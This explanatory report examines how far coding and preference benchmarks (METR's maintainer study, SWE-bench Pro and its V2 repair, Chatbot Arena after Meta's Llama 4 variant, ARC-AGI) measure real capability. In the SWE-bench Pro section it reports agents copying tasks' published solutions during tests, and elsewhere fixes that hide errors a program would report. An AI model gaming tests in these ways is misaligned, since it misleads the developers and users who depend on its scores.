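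In one task, Claude had to write a function that cuts up text without splitting emoji and other characters made of several parts. Its function did the same job as the human version, but it was longer, checked its inputs unnecessarily and didn't use an existing function that counts such characters. The attempt also lacked adequate tests and documentation. METR estimated that a person could fix all this in 15 minutes.

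The four attempts that passed the tests needed an estimated 26 minutes of repair on average, about a third of the time the original developers took for the whole task. METR calls these estimates very rough, and they leave out the time a developer would spend reading the code and finding the faults. Even so, code that isn't ready to merge may save a developer a good deal of work.

### One attempt without feedback

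In both studies the models could not revise their code after submitting it. Human developers usually revise theirs after a maintainer comments on it, so METR warns against treating its results as a fair comparison between people and AI. METR also does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and it thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems with quality and project standards. If so, some of the apparent capability gap comes from the test setup.

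Evidence from real projects suggests that AI-written code holds up well once maintainers have accepted it. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) tracked 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days to see how often developers undid them. Developers undid changes by OpenAI's Codex about half as often as human ones, and changes by Devin, a coding agent from Cognition, about 1.3 times as often. For Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code, the rate was not clearly different from the human one. This doesn't contradict METR's findings, because all of these pull requests had already passed review.

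METR's reviews were also somewhat artificial because they used old issues and no automated checks. All the fixes came from a single test setup, which Epoch AI substantially upgraded in February 2026, after the runs that METR used. METR guesses that a better setup would raise test scores and acceptance rates about equally, but nobody has checked.

### Evidence on newer models

The newest model in METR's study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025. By September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 97% on SWE-bench Verified, according to the testing company Vals AI. As of late November 2026, METR's *Notes*, a list of its informal research updates, did not include a repeat of the maintainer study with newer models. Several other tests give some idea of how newer models would do in such a study.

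Snorkel AI's Senior SWE-Bench reports one score for code that works and a lower one that also counts the quality of the design. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, published these results in early July:

| Model | Works | Works and is well designed | Share of working solutions that are well designed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.8% | 15.9% | 28% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 46.5% | 29.1% | 63% |
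| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.8% | 25.0% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.5% | 17.4% | 44% |

As in METR's study, OpenAI's model was weaker on quality than its test score suggested. It had the highest score for working code but the lowest once quality counted. OpenAI had caught up by the end of July, when Snorkel AI (2026) published results in which GPT-5.6 Sol tied with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 at 34.7%. Some of OpenAI's gain may come from changes to the benchmark, since Claude Opus 4.8's score also rose, from 25.0% to 30.5%.

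*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Cognition benchmark that directly tests whether a maintainer would merge a model's code. More than 20 maintainers wrote its 150 tasks and the grading criteria, and each prompt includes the project's guidelines on testing and style. Code that fails any essential criterion gets zero, and other code gets a weighted score for quality. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. Including the guidelines was therefore not enough to make its code reliably acceptable on difficult tasks.

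Some of the essential criteria are very strict. One task asked for a new function to print all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the rest the old way. The output was identical, but the code failed because a later change to the function could send the lines to different places. A maintainer could reasonably object to this, but passing the code isn't a false acceptance by SWE-bench Verified's standards.

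By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had reached 54.6% on the 100 hardest tasks in version 1.1 of FrontierCode, according to LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark results. Acceptable code can lose points for minor faults, so the share of attempts that met every essential criterion must have been at least 54.6%. Cognition, which runs the benchmark, also sells a coding agent, and Epoch AI considers the available information insufficient to judge the quality of version 1.1. The benchmark has no separate score for working code, so it can't show how far tests alone would overstate a model's performance.

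Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, also used SWE-bench Verified to test the common complaint that AI models change more code than they need to. They took 6,728 passing fixes by 18 recent models, undid each block of changes in turn and reran the tests. If the tests still passed, they counted the block as unneeded. The typical model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developers, but most of the extra lines were tests and documentation. On average, 88.7% of the blocks of code in a model's fix were necessary, compared with 86.4% for the developers. Under a stricter check, which also counted a block as necessary if it changed the program's behaviour in the same way as the human fix, the developers were 4.5 points ahead.

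Unneeded code therefore probably explains little of any remaining gap for these models, but it could still give a maintainer a reason to reject a fix. Goel and colleagues found that 89% of the unneeded blocks they checked changed what the program did, for example by hiding an error it would otherwise have reported.

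## SWE-bench Pro: a replacement with broken tasks

When OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it urged other developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder programming benchmark that Scale AI had designed to resist contamination. The best reported score on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation after its own audit suggested that about 30% of those tasks were broken.

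### Public, held-out and commercial tasks

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories. The public set, whose scores developers usually quote, has 731 tasks from 11 open-source projects. The held-out set has 858 tasks from 12 others, and Scale AI keeps it private to check later whether developers have tuned their models to the public tasks. The commercial set has 276 tasks from the private code of 18 startups. Scale AI publishes its scores but not the code.

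The open-source projects all have copyleft licences, which let people reuse code only if they share their own versions on the same terms. Scale AI expected this to discourage AI companies from training on the code, but the licences don't stop anyone from downloading it. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that Anthropic screened both SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Verified for signs of memorisation when it released Claude Opus 4.7, so it evidently did not rely on the licences.

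The tasks work like those in SWE-bench Verified but are much larger. The average reference fix changes 107.4 lines of code in 4.1 files, while 161 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified need changes to only one or two lines. Scale AI tried to keep the tests from rejecting correct fixes by having people rewrite each issue, add a list of requirements based on the tests, and name any new functions the tests would call. When Deng and colleagues left out the requirements and function names, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%, so the scores depend heavily on how well people wrote the requirements.

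### The drop from 80% to 23%

The gap between scores of about 80% on SWE-bench Verified and 23% on SWE-bench Pro is a poor measure of contamination in the older benchmark, though many people took it as one. Part of the problem is that the two scores come from different models. GPT-5 scored 23.3% on SWE-bench Pro in September 2025. Claude Opus 4.5, which came out later, scored 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified and, in Anthropic's own test, 51.6% on SWE-bench Pro, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. Its gap was 29 points, about half of the 57 points in the popular comparison.

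The test setup also lowered the first scores. GPT-5 scored 23.3% with a limit of 50 steps and $2 per task. At a higher reasoning setting, it scored 25.9% under the same limits and 41.8% with up to 250 steps and no cost limit. In 394 of its 541 failures under the tighter limits, GPT-5 submitted no code, mostly because it misused its tools. CAIS later found that GPT-5 scored about 25 points higher with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, than with a plain command line. The difference was about four points for GPT-5.4. Much of the rise from 23.3% to 80.3% may therefore reflect better test setups.

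SWE-bench Pro's tasks are also harder than those in SWE-bench Verified. They involve more code and several programming languages instead of only Python, so a model that had memorized nothing from either benchmark would probably still score lower on SWE-bench Pro. Contamination may explain part of the gap, since disguising the code in SWE-bench Verified lowered scores by 6 to 11 points.

By 2026, developers were reporting much smaller gaps between SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro scores. Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0% on Verified and about 80% on Pro. Models may have become better at large tasks, or the Pro tasks may have leaked into training data too.

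### Scores on private code

The commercial set gives better protection against contamination, because its code has never been public. Morph, a company that sells access to AI models, reproduced Scale AI's results for both sets in September 2026. Scale AI had tested four of the models with the same software, called mini-swe-agent, on both:

| Model | Public set | Commercial set | Difference in points |
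|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | 51.5% | −10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 43.4% | −15.7 |
| Muse Spark | 55.0% | 44.7% | −10.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% | −4.8 |

Each commercial score has a margin of error of about six points, so Claude Opus 4.6's drop could be due to chance, but GPT-5.4's is too large for that. Startup code may also be harder to work on than the open-source projects, so we can't tell from the drops how much of them is due to contamination. A company with private code should still expect results closer to the commercial scores.

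Morph also lists much larger drops for older models, such as GPT-5's fall from 41.8% to 14.9%, but these seem to compare scores from two different test setups. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, the benchmark's official results page, compares the 14.9% with GPT-5's public score of about 23% under the tighter limits, a drop of about eight points instead of 27.

The held-out set would be a closer match for the public one, because Scale AI built it in the same way from the same kind of project. A model that did much better on the public tasks than on the held-out ones would probably have been tuned to the public tasks or have seen them in training. But Scale AI's public leaderboards do not include held-out results.

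### OpenAI's audit

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit of the 731 public tasks. An automated filter checked each task's instructions, tests and model attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then had the flagged tasks reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents inspected each task several times, running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review classified 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the public set. In the other, five experienced software engineers examined each task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%.

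OpenAI sorted the faults into four categories. Overly strict tests require implementation details that the instructions don't mention. Underspecified prompts leave out behaviour that the tests require and that a programmer could not reasonably infer. Misleading prompts point towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests. These three faults lower scores by causing false rejections. The fourth, low-coverage tests, raises scores because incomplete code can pass when the tests check too little of the requested feature.

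The two reviews differed most on low-coverage tests. The agent-assisted review found them in 4.1% of the public tasks, while the engineers chose them as the main fault in 9.4%. Even the higher figure may be too low, because the filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, which are more likely to reveal a test that rejects good code than one that accepts bad code. Neither review covered the 445 tasks the filter had not flagged.

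### What a score of 80.3% implies

Claude Fable 5 scored 80.3% in Anthropic's own test setup, according to Wombatech. If 30% of the tasks are broken, passing every sound task would earn only 70%, so at least 10.3 percentage points must have come from broken ones. That minimum is 7.7 points (56 tasks) using the agent-assisted review's figure of 27.4%, and 14.4 points (105 tasks) using the engineers' figure of 34.1%.

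Low-coverage tests can explain only some of these passes. By the agent-assisted review's figures, they account for at most 4.1 of the 7.7 points, which leaves 3.6 points, or 26 tasks. By the engineers' figures, they account for at most 9.4 of the 14.4 points, which leaves 5.0. The model must have earned the remaining points on tasks with strict tests or faulty instructions.

A model can pass such tasks without cheating, for example by following a project's conventions and happening to choose the exact error message that a test requires. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, roughly estimate how often this happens. They had two AI models read each task's instructions and tests and judge whether every reasonable solution would pass. On tasks that earlier evidence had classified, this method caught 89% of those with overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the fair ones.

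Aggarwal and Hu's method flagged 35% of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks and 23% of SWE-bench Verified's. On SWE-bench Verified, the 30 best systems solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. At a 31% rate, a model would pass about 53 of the 170 broken SWE-bench Pro tasks that did not have low-coverage tests, twice the 26 needed to explain the score. But the systems may have remembered some of SWE-bench Verified's older fixes, so 31% could be too high for unfamiliar tasks.

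The 80.3% score could be too high or too low, depending on whether the code behind the passes and failures was correct. If the model's code was incomplete for every low-coverage task it passed and wrong for every task it failed, the score was 4.1 to 9.4 points too high. If all its code was correct, including for the tasks it failed, the score was 19.7 points too low. Agents could also find a task's published solution during the test. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that when testers prevented this for one frontier model, it failed 114 of the 351 tasks it had previously solved by copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings before OpenAI withdrew its recommendation, because some models copied solutions.

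### Two smaller audits

The day after OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in February, one critic posted an audit, done with Claude's help, of 100 randomly chosen tasks. Lenient tests were among the most common faults. For example, one task from the forum software NodeBB was to let users register with an invitation and no email address. Both tests supplied an email address, so they never checked the new feature.

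Another task, taken from Flipt, a tool for switching a program's features on and off, required wrong behaviour. It involved an operator that checks whether a value is absent from a list. The number 3 is not in the list 5, 3.14159, 4, so the operator should return true, but the test passes only if it returns false. Flipt's developers had originally made the operator behave like its opposite, "is one of", and later corrected it. The benchmark kept the tests from before the correction, so a model that followed the instructions would fail.

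This audit found more leniency than OpenAI's did, perhaps because it started from random tasks instead of ones that a filter had flagged. But it relied largely on the judgment of one person and an AI model.

Datacurve, a company that builds AI training data, published a different kind of audit in May 2026, in which an AI judge examined solutions from ten model configurations. Each configuration had attempted 30 randomly chosen tasks three times. According to VentureBeat, SWE-bench Pro's tests accepted 8.5% of wrong solutions and rejected 24% of correct ones.

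If these rates held for every model, a perfect model would score 76%. GPT-5's 23.3% would be about right, because the errors nearly cancel at that level, while GPT-5.4's 59.1% on Scale AI's leaderboard would correspond to a true score of about 75%. But Claude Fable 5 scored 80.3%, above the 76% maximum, so the rates cannot hold for that model in Anthropic's setup. Thirty tasks are also too few for a precise estimate, however many attempts the models make at each.

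Datacurve has a stake in the result because it makes a rival benchmark, DeepSWE. Epoch AI describes DeepSWE as 113 original tasks in 91 open-source projects, with hand-written graders that check what the code does rather than how the model wrote it. Datacurve found that these graders accepted 0.3% of wrong solutions and rejected 1.1% of correct ones.

Another research team's results also favour DeepSWE. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) describes an AI-based check of test quality that kept 110 of the 113 DeepSWE tasks (97%) but only 461 of the 731 SWE-bench Pro tasks (63%).

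### Scores after the repairs

Scale AI repaired the public set with another company, Reflection AI, and released the result as V2 in September 2026. Dan and colleagues report that the team repaired 391 tasks and removed 89, which left 642. These changes affected 66% of the original tasks. That figure is not comparable with OpenAI's 30%, because 223 of the repairs changed only grading files, for example to stop the grader from running a project's entire set of tests.

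In 141 of the tasks that the team repaired or removed, the tests required something that the instructions didn't mention, and in another 15 the tests contradicted the instructions. The instructions for one task, for example, were to use a folder's name when an app had no other name. In two of the test runs, the model followed this instruction and reported "Sample.app", but the test required "Sample".

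Faults that made tasks too easy were less common. The tests checked too little in 34 tasks (4.7% of the original set), close to the lower of OpenAI's two figures. In 22 tasks, the instructions revealed part of the solution.

Scores on V2 are far higher than the scores that developers had reported on the original tasks, which Morph lists:

| Model | Original tasks | V2 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
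| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.6% | 95.5% | +30.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.2% | 93.2% | +30.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 63.4% | 92.4% | +29.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 64.8% | 87.2% | +22.4 |

Removing tasks explains only part of the change. GPT-5.6 Sol's original score corresponds to about 472 solved tasks. If it had failed all 89 tasks the team later removed, removing them alone would have raised its score to 73.5%. The other 22 points must come from the repairs or from differences in the test setup. V2's stricter rules against copying should, if anything, have lowered scores.

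Some repairs may have made the tasks easier as well as fairer, because most changes to the instructions added an exact value, order or piece of text that the tests required. The team tried to limit this by describing what the code should do without saying how to write it. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference fix, then had to write a solution that passed the tests using only the new instructions.

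The original scores of these 2026 models were therefore probably too low, as strong models' scores had been on FrontierMath before Epoch AI corrected the answer key. The evidence is weaker for Claude Fable 5's 80.3%, because Dan and colleagues did not test that model on V2. Its successor, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 99.1%.

The best model on V2, Claude Opus 5, solved 638 of the 642 tasks, so V2's tests rejected good code from that model at most four times. The score is little evidence of whether the tests still accept bad code, because a model would also score close to 100% if they missed some of its mistakes. The team removed tasks whose tests it found too weak but wrote almost no new tests. V2 also gives models more complete instructions than programmers usually get, so a near-perfect score is not evidence that a model can work out what a vague request requires.

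## Chatbot Arena and Llama 4: tuning and selecting models for a leaderboard

Chatbot Arena ranks AI models by how often people prefer their answers. It has no fixed questions that could leak and no answer key that could contain errors, but a developer can still raise a model's rating by tuning it to voters' tastes, or by testing many versions and publishing only the best result. In April 2025 Meta advertised a second-place rating for an experimental version of Llama 4, but the version it released ranked 32nd.

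### How votes become ratings

LMSYS, a group of researchers from Berkeley and other universities, launched Chatbot Arena in May 2023. The site later became LMArena and then Arena. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a visitor types a prompt and sees two answers, labelled "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation, then votes for A, for B, for a tie or for "both are bad", and only then learns the models' names.

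The site turns votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that people also use to rank players in games and sports. It finds the ratings that best fit all the results, taking into account how strong each model's opponents were. If one model's rating is *d* points higher than another's, its expected chance of winning a vote, leaving ties aside, is

*P* = 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

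A 10-point lead means a 51.4% chance of winning, a 100-point lead 64%, and a 400-point lead 91%. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, so a rating of 1400 doesn't correspond to any share of tasks solved.

Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) reported in *Chatbot Arena* that visitors' votes agreed well with those of expert raters. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that people were evaluating billions of dollars of investment based on the leaderboard's scores.

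### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Willison records that when Meta announced Llama 4, it said an "experimental chat version" of Maverick, one of the models in the series, had a rating of 1417 on LMArena. That rating put it in second place.

Two days after the release, LMArena posted that Meta had customised this version to appeal to human voters and should have made that clearer. The Verge Today's *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming* quotes Meta spokesperson Ashley Gabriel, who called it a "chat optimized version" and said the company experiments with "all types of custom variants". According to Willison (2025), LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's head-to-head results, said it would tighten its policies, and added the publicly downloadable version to the leaderboard. Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that the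 downloadable version ranked 32nd, below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been out for some time.

Each rating may have been accurate for the version that voters saw. The error was advertising one model with another model's rating, a form of selective reporting. The released Maverick ranked 15th of 101 models at the time on Epoch AI's index, which combines results from many benchmarks (Epoch AI, *Llama 4 Maverick*). The Arena leaderboard and Epoch AI's index cover different models, but both place the released Maverick well below second.

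Meta was also accused of training Llama 4 on benchmark test sets, which it denied. Particle.news' *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks* reports that Ahmad Al-Dahle, a Meta executive, said others had failed to reproduce Meta's results because of differences between cloud services.

Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit". According to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*, he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. This is compatible with Meta's denial, because a company can pick the highest-scoring model for each test without training any of them on the questions.

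### Private testing

Many developers tested models on the site before releasing them. In 2025, LMArena reported that there had been more than 300 such tests. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) investigated who ran them and what they gained. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on the site.

Between January and March 2025, the team automatically collected about 5,900 battles and asked the anonymous models who had made them. It identified 27 private variants from Meta, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon from the answers, but none from universities. Meta had another 16 on the separate leaderboard for models that process images. These counts are approximate because models can be wrong about their own origins. Meta was also probably testing more than usual during this period, which included the run-up to Llama 4.

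A developer could see the ratings of all its variants and publish only the highest. Singh and colleagues argue that this breaks an assumption of the Bradley-Terry model, because the published rating is no longer an unbiased measurement.

### How much luck adds to the best rating

Suppose a developer submits ten variants, each with a true rating of 1300. Their measured ratings will vary by chance because each rests on a limited number of votes. If the standard deviation is 10 points, which is about what 1,200 votes per variant would produce, some variants will score around 1290 and others around 1310. These errors tend to cancel out across all ten, but the developer publishes only the highest rating. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the published rating will be about 1315 on average.

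The developer has gained 15 points without improving the model. This raises the model's predicted chance of beating an equally good one only from 50% to 52%, but it can move the model up several places in the ranking. Singh and colleagues submitted the same Cohere model twice under different names and got ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them.

Each additional variant tested inflates the best score by less. With 3,000 votes each, the standard deviation falls to 6.3 points, and the best of 27 equally good variants would score about 13 points too high. Luck of that size could move a model up a few places, but it is a poor explanation for the difference between 32nd and second place. Most of that difference probably came from Meta's customisation.

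New votes also reduce the part of the score that came from luck. If the site combines 1,200 votes from the private test with 1,200 votes collected after release, the expected excess falls from 15 points to about 8.

Real variants differ in how much voters like them, which changes the calculation. If 50 variants have true ratings with a standard deviation of 20 points and each gets 3,000 votes, the best measured rating will be about 47 points above the average variant's true rating. About 43 of those points reflect voters' real preference for that variant, and about 4 are luck. Singh and colleagues treat the whole increase as bias. The increase is an unfair advantage over a competitor who can test only one variant, but most of it would remain however many new votes were collected.

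### Training on the Arena's data

Private tests also give developers data, because a company that runs its own model receives every prompt visitors send it. Under an earlier version of LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, developers of unreleased models could also receive up to 20% of the votes. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of the site's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together accounted for 29.7%.

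Old prompts are useful because some recur. Of the prompts that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, or 9% counting near-copies.

To estimate what training on such data could achieve, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model that differed only in how much of their training data came from the Arena. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena visitors, with GPT-4o as the judge. The table also gives their scores on the multiple-choice test MMLU:

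| Share of Arena data | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while the MMLU score stayed about the same. Singh and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to do well on Arena-style prompts without becoming better in general. But MMLU is a multiple-choice test, so a model could become much better at explaining things or following instructions without improving its score.

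The choice of judge also matters. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, 2025) found that AI judges prioritize style over factual accuracy, so the trained models may have won mainly by sounding more like the answers GPT-4o prefers.

### LMArena's reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes six claims and adds a comment on how the site chooses which models to show.

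LMArena and the paper disagree about the share of open models mostly because they define "open" differently. LMArena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open-source models and put the share of open models at 40.9%. The lower figure excludes models whose weights anyone can download but whose licences restrict their use. The paper's own figures for the two groups, 8.9% and 29.7%, add up to 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's number.

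LMArena was right to reject the claim that private testing could add 100 points. That number came from a simulation in which the researchers chose how much the variants differed. Ten variants would produce such a gain only if their ratings had a standard deviation of about 65 points. Another part of the paper gives a gain of 50 points for 20 variants, which requires a standard deviation of 27. That spread is more plausible, since two real variants of a larger Cohere model differed by 38 points, but one pair is little evidence.

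LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The method used above gives 14 for equally good variants, so LMArena's estimate is about the right size. LMArena added that any larger gain must come from substantial improvements to the model, but that holds only if "improvement" means that voters like the answers more.

LMArena also objected to the comparison of two identical models because their margins of error overlapped. LMArena is right about the overlap, and the 17-point difference could easily be due to chance. But a developer who publishes the higher of two ratings benefits from such chance differences.

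LMArena answered the charge of favouritism by saying that any developer could submit as many variants as its capacity allowed, and that its testing policy had been public since March 2024. Willison (2024) quotes that policy, which offered anonymous tests of unreleased models. The quoted passage doesn't mention testing several variants at once, however, and LMArena promised in its reply to state explicitly that this was allowed. Singh and colleagues therefore had a point about transparency, although they did not prove that LMArena had turned smaller developers away.

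LMArena's objection to the training experiment is also partly valid. The researchers reported a relative gain of 112%, but they measured it on ArenaHard, where no humans vote. Nobody has shown how many rating points the training would add on the live site.

LMArena confirmed that it showed the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. This explains some of the unequal access to data but doesn't remove it.

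### Adjusting for length and style

The site's organisers were already studying the effect of style before Llama 4. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (August 2024) introduced an adjustment for it after people asked why the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models so low.

*Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, adds four features to the Bradley-Terry model: the differences between the two answers in length and in the number of headings, lists and pieces of bold text. The Bradley-Terry model estimates how much each feature helps an answer win, along with the strength of each AI model. An AI model that wins mostly because its answers are long loses rating points, since the length feature now accounts for those wins. The length difference is measured relative to the two answers' combined length, so 20 extra words matter much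 more in a short answer than in a long one.

Length had by far the largest effect. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most frontier models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first.

The experimental Maverick dropped from second to fifth with this adjustment, according to The Decoder. A later version, which also adjusted for emoji and tone, lowered the ranks of the experimental Maverick and Grok-3 and raised that of Claude 3.7. Answers with a very positive tone beat neutral ones 64% of the time, the win rate expected of a model with a 100-point lead.

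These adjustments cannot fully separate style from quality, because styles were not assigned at random. If voters prefer a longer answer because it explains its reasoning, adjusting for length takes away points the model deserved. The adjustments can also miss qualities that voters like but the features don't measure, such as humour or flattery.

### Pleasing voters and improving answers

Tuning can make answers more accurate, more complete or easier to use, or it can merely please voters who would change their minds after checking the facts. Votes alone don't show which has happened, because visitors often ask about things they don't know and can't easily check. In *Style Over Substance* (2025), raters judged answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. *From Lists to Emojis* reports that models can rank higher on Chatbot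 Arena by exploiting a preference for lists, bold text and emoji.

A book chapter published by Manning argues that people benefit when training makes a model more fun to use, and gives the high ratings of Llama 3 as an example. This is a fair defence of a model that people use for conversation. It is less persuasive for someone choosing a model to summarise contracts, because a cheerful tone does not make up for a missed clause.

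The experimental Maverick remained in fifth place after the adjustment for length and formatting, so these features do not explain all of its lead over the released version. The rest may have come from its tone or from better content. Fact-checking both versions' answers to the same prompts would help settle this.

### What the case implies for other benchmarks

The Llama 4 episode is evidence about rankings based on preference, but only weak evidence about scores on tasks with checkable answers, because emoji don't affect whether a number matches an answer key or a program passes its tests.

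Choosing the best of many variants can also inflate benchmark scores, as commenters feared when OpenAI had access to FrontierMath. Luck alone adds little, however. If a model solves 80% of a benchmark's 500 tasks, the standard deviation from chance is at most 1.8 percentage points, so the best of ten equally good variants would score, on average, less than three points too high. A larger risk is that a developer reports one model's score and releases another. This can happen on any benchmark, even one with a hidden test set, and it happened with o3 on FrontierMath.

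### Rules and standing in 2026

Arena's current rules, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still let developers test several unreleased variants and see the results privately. Developers don't have to publish the ratings of variants they abandon, although Singh and colleagues considered such a requirement the most urgent reform.

Other rules are stricter than in April 2025. If a developer tested a model before release, its rating carries a "preliminary" label until enough new votes come in. A developer that wants a rating published while a model is available only on Arena must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. If it releases a different one, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can retest it. The label helps with ratings inflated by luck, and the written confirmation addresses the kind of substitution that Meta made. Neither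 rule prevents a developer from trying many styles on voters and releasing the most popular.

Arena has also changed how it counts votes. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that since July 2025 Arena has limited how often repeated prompts count, which removes about 10% of votes, and has discarded conversations in which a user tried to identify a model. It now gives more weight to battles between models that rarely appear. In May 2026 it began counting votes from comparisons inserted into ordinary chats, and corrected for voters' tendency to favour the answer on the left.

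The site still adds major new models soon after release, but it is now a company that sells evaluations to AI developers, including firms like those whose models it ranks. When it became a company, it promised to stay neutral.

In June 2026 Arena launched Agent Arena, which ranks models partly on what users do during longer tasks, such as downloading a file or asking for another attempt. This reduces reliance on votes but creates other grading problems. One measure gave a model credit for fixing a mistake after a user corrected it but none for getting the task right the first time, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit. Arena changed the measure in September.

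## ARC-AGI: hidden questions, new versions and different test setups

ARC-AGI is a series of visual puzzles that people can solve without training but that AI models could rarely solve for years. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, bases official scores on hidden questions and has twice introduced a new version as models improved. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 98.5% on version 1, 95.8% on version 2 and 100% on version 3. Leaked questions probably do not explain these scores, but developers may have trained their models on huge numbers of similar puzzles, and version 3 scores depend heavily on the test setup.

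### The three versions

The AI researcher François Chollet published the first version of ARC-AGI in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In a simple puzzle, the first grid might contain green outlines, and the second might be the same grid with each closed outline filled in yellow. The new grid may include an outline with a gap, and the solver must leave the space inside that outline empty. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorising one answer doesn't help with the next.

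Version 2, released in March 2025, has the same format as version 1, but its puzzles often require several rules or steps. People take about 30 seconds on average to solve a version 1 puzzle and 300 seconds to solve a version 2 puzzle, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

Version 3, released in March 2026, consists of turn-based games on a 64 × 64 grid. Players get no instructions, so they have to discover what the controls do and how to win. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The score for each level depends on how many actions the model takes (*a*) compared with a typical person who finished the level (*h*):

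level score = (*h*/*a*)²

Version 3 scores a model on how many actions it needs compared with a person. If a person needs 10 actions to finish a level, a model that needs 20 scores 25% and a model that needs 100 scores 1%. A model could therefore finish every game and still score only 25% because it took twice as many actions. Unfinished levels score zero, later levels count for more, and a cap limits the credit for using fewer actions than the human figure. At least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it, but OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

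All three versions of ARC-AGI have public questions that anyone can study. ARC Prize tests commercial models on a "semi-private" set, which it has to send to the developers' servers, so there is a small risk of leaks. It keeps a fully private set for its annual contest. Version 2 has about ten public puzzles for every private one. Version 3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private and 55 fully private. ARC Prize deliberately made the hidden games harder than the public ones and gave them different mechanics.

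### How scores rose

The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of version 1's private puzzles, and the best result in the 2024 contest was 53.5%. In December 2024 an unreleased version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the semi-private set, or 87.5% with much more computing power. On version 2, the released o3 scored only 3% in May 2025, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). Claude Opus 4.5 reached 37.6% by the end of 2025. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 89.2% for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and 95.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

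Version 3 scores rose even faster. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in early July 2026, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% two weeks later. In September ARC Prize began publishing scores from an adapted setup alongside its standard one. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, and ARC Prize's own pages give these results on the hidden games:

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup | Difference in points |
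|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 |

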